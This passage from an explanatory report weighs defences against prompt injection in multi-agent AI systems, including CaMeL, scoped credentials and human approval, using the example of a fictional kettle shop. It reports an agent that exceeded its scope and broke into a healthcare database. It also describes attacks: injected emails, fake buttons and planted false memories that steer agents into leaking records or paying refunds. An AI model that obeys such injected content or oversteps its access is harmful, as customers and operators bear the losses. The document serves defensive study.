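Most of the loss therefore comes from fixing each agent's plan in advance, and little from securing the messages between agents. A CaMeL agent can respond to something unexpected only if its plan already contains a branch for it, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step. In several cases, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the right machine or date returned data for a different one, and the agent above it carried on without noticing.

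Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems in which every agent takes instructions from one agent above it. Tarn Kettles' agents message each other directly and share notes, so the guarantee would cover them only if they stopped doing both. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that the software's interpreter can lose track of a value's origin when outside data influenced it only indirectly, by determining which branch of the plan ran.

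Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen need much longer plans. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in CaMeL's usual tests. Their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake button to send the agent down a branch that the plan already contained.

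The trade-off between security and usefulness may ease. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that RANDORI, a newer design, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness, though the researchers are describing their own system.

### Tarn Kettles with the controls in place

Tarn Kettles could combine several of these controls without rebuilding everything. In the version below, conventional code matches each email to an order and issues credentials only for that order.

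| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Reads the whole inbox and writes to anyone | Reads one email and replies only to the address on the customer's record |
| Records agent | Reads and edits any record | Reads one customer's record, and changes an address only after the customer confirms it through a link |
| Refund agent | Pays up to £200, any number of times | Refunds an order once, to the original card, for no more than the price paid, with staff approval above £50 |
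| Case notes | Every agent reads and writes all of them | Agents see only the current case, and every line has a label showing its origin |

The mail agent can still get the other two to act, so D(x) is the same as before. But the reach has shrunk from the union of P(y) to the union of P_c(y), where P_c(y) is what agent y may do in case c. An injected email can now expose one customer's record and refund one £38 kettle, whereas before it could have exposed all 40,000 customers' records and led to repeated £200 payments.

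Some fraud remains possible. A customer can falsely claim that a kettle arrived cracked, as they could with a human clerk. A stranger can also forge a customer's email address, but the refund would go to the real customer's card, so Tarn Kettles would lose £38 and the forger would gain nothing. A daily cap on refunds would limit the losses if someone did this repeatedly out of spite.

A strict reading of the Rule of Two would forbid this design, because small refunds still go out without a person's approval. Tarn Kettles could argue that the automatic order check is enough, since Meta accepts other "reliable means of validation" besides a person's approval.

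The controls also prevent the agents from doing some useful work. The agents can no longer help a customer who writes from a new email address, or one whose original card has expired. They can't follow a letter from a customer's insurer that sets out what the shop should do. And because they see one case at a time, they won't notice that six people have reported cracked kettles from the same batch. If the company gets 200 emails a day and one in ten now needs six minutes of a person's time, the controls take up two hours of staff time daily.

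### Tired reviewers, filters and running costs

The £50 threshold is there partly to protect the reviewer's attention. If Tarn Kettles pays 60 refunds a day and someone approves each in 30 seconds, the work takes half an hour. If only six exceed £50, the same half-hour allows five minutes for each, which is enough to open the original email. Nobody has established how many requests a reviewer can handle before approval becomes a habit, so companies must largely guess where to set such thresholds.

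The content of approval requests matters as much as their number. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a button marked "Update customer record" can hide direct changes to a live database. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected system and where any data will go. Even that may not help if the agent sounds convincing. Sotiropoulos describes a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant, misled by a false memory, reports that it has verified the policy requirements.

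Some approval systems let an action proceed if nobody answers in time. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for a weekend, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing the action by default.

Filters that look for suspicious text can stop crude attacks, but Foerster and colleagues call this kind of pattern recognition fragile, and persistent attackers tend to get past these filters.

Stronger designs also cost more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL on GPT-4o and found that a typical task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A company that spends £1,000 a month on its model would pay about £2,800 for the same work, before counting the tasks CaMeL fails to finish. OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work too difficult, employees may turn to tools their employer doesn't supervise.

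### How many companies apply these controls

Public evidence on adoption of these defences is thin and mostly indirect. In KPMG's spring survey, the most common supervision plan was to check agents' output but not each action, which falls short of approving consequential actions before they happen. VentureBeat's polling found that one in five enterprises couldn't stop a runaway agent's spending, so they lacked even a basic limit.

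*After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examines recent cases in which agents exceeded their intended scope, including an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian healthcare database while doing research. Monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. But companies whose controls work don't produce such incidents, so these cases can't show how common good controls are.

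None of these figures covers the controls that most reduced the reach at Tarn Kettles. A more useful survey would record how long agents' credentials last, whether each credential is limited to a single task, and which agents can assign tasks to others.
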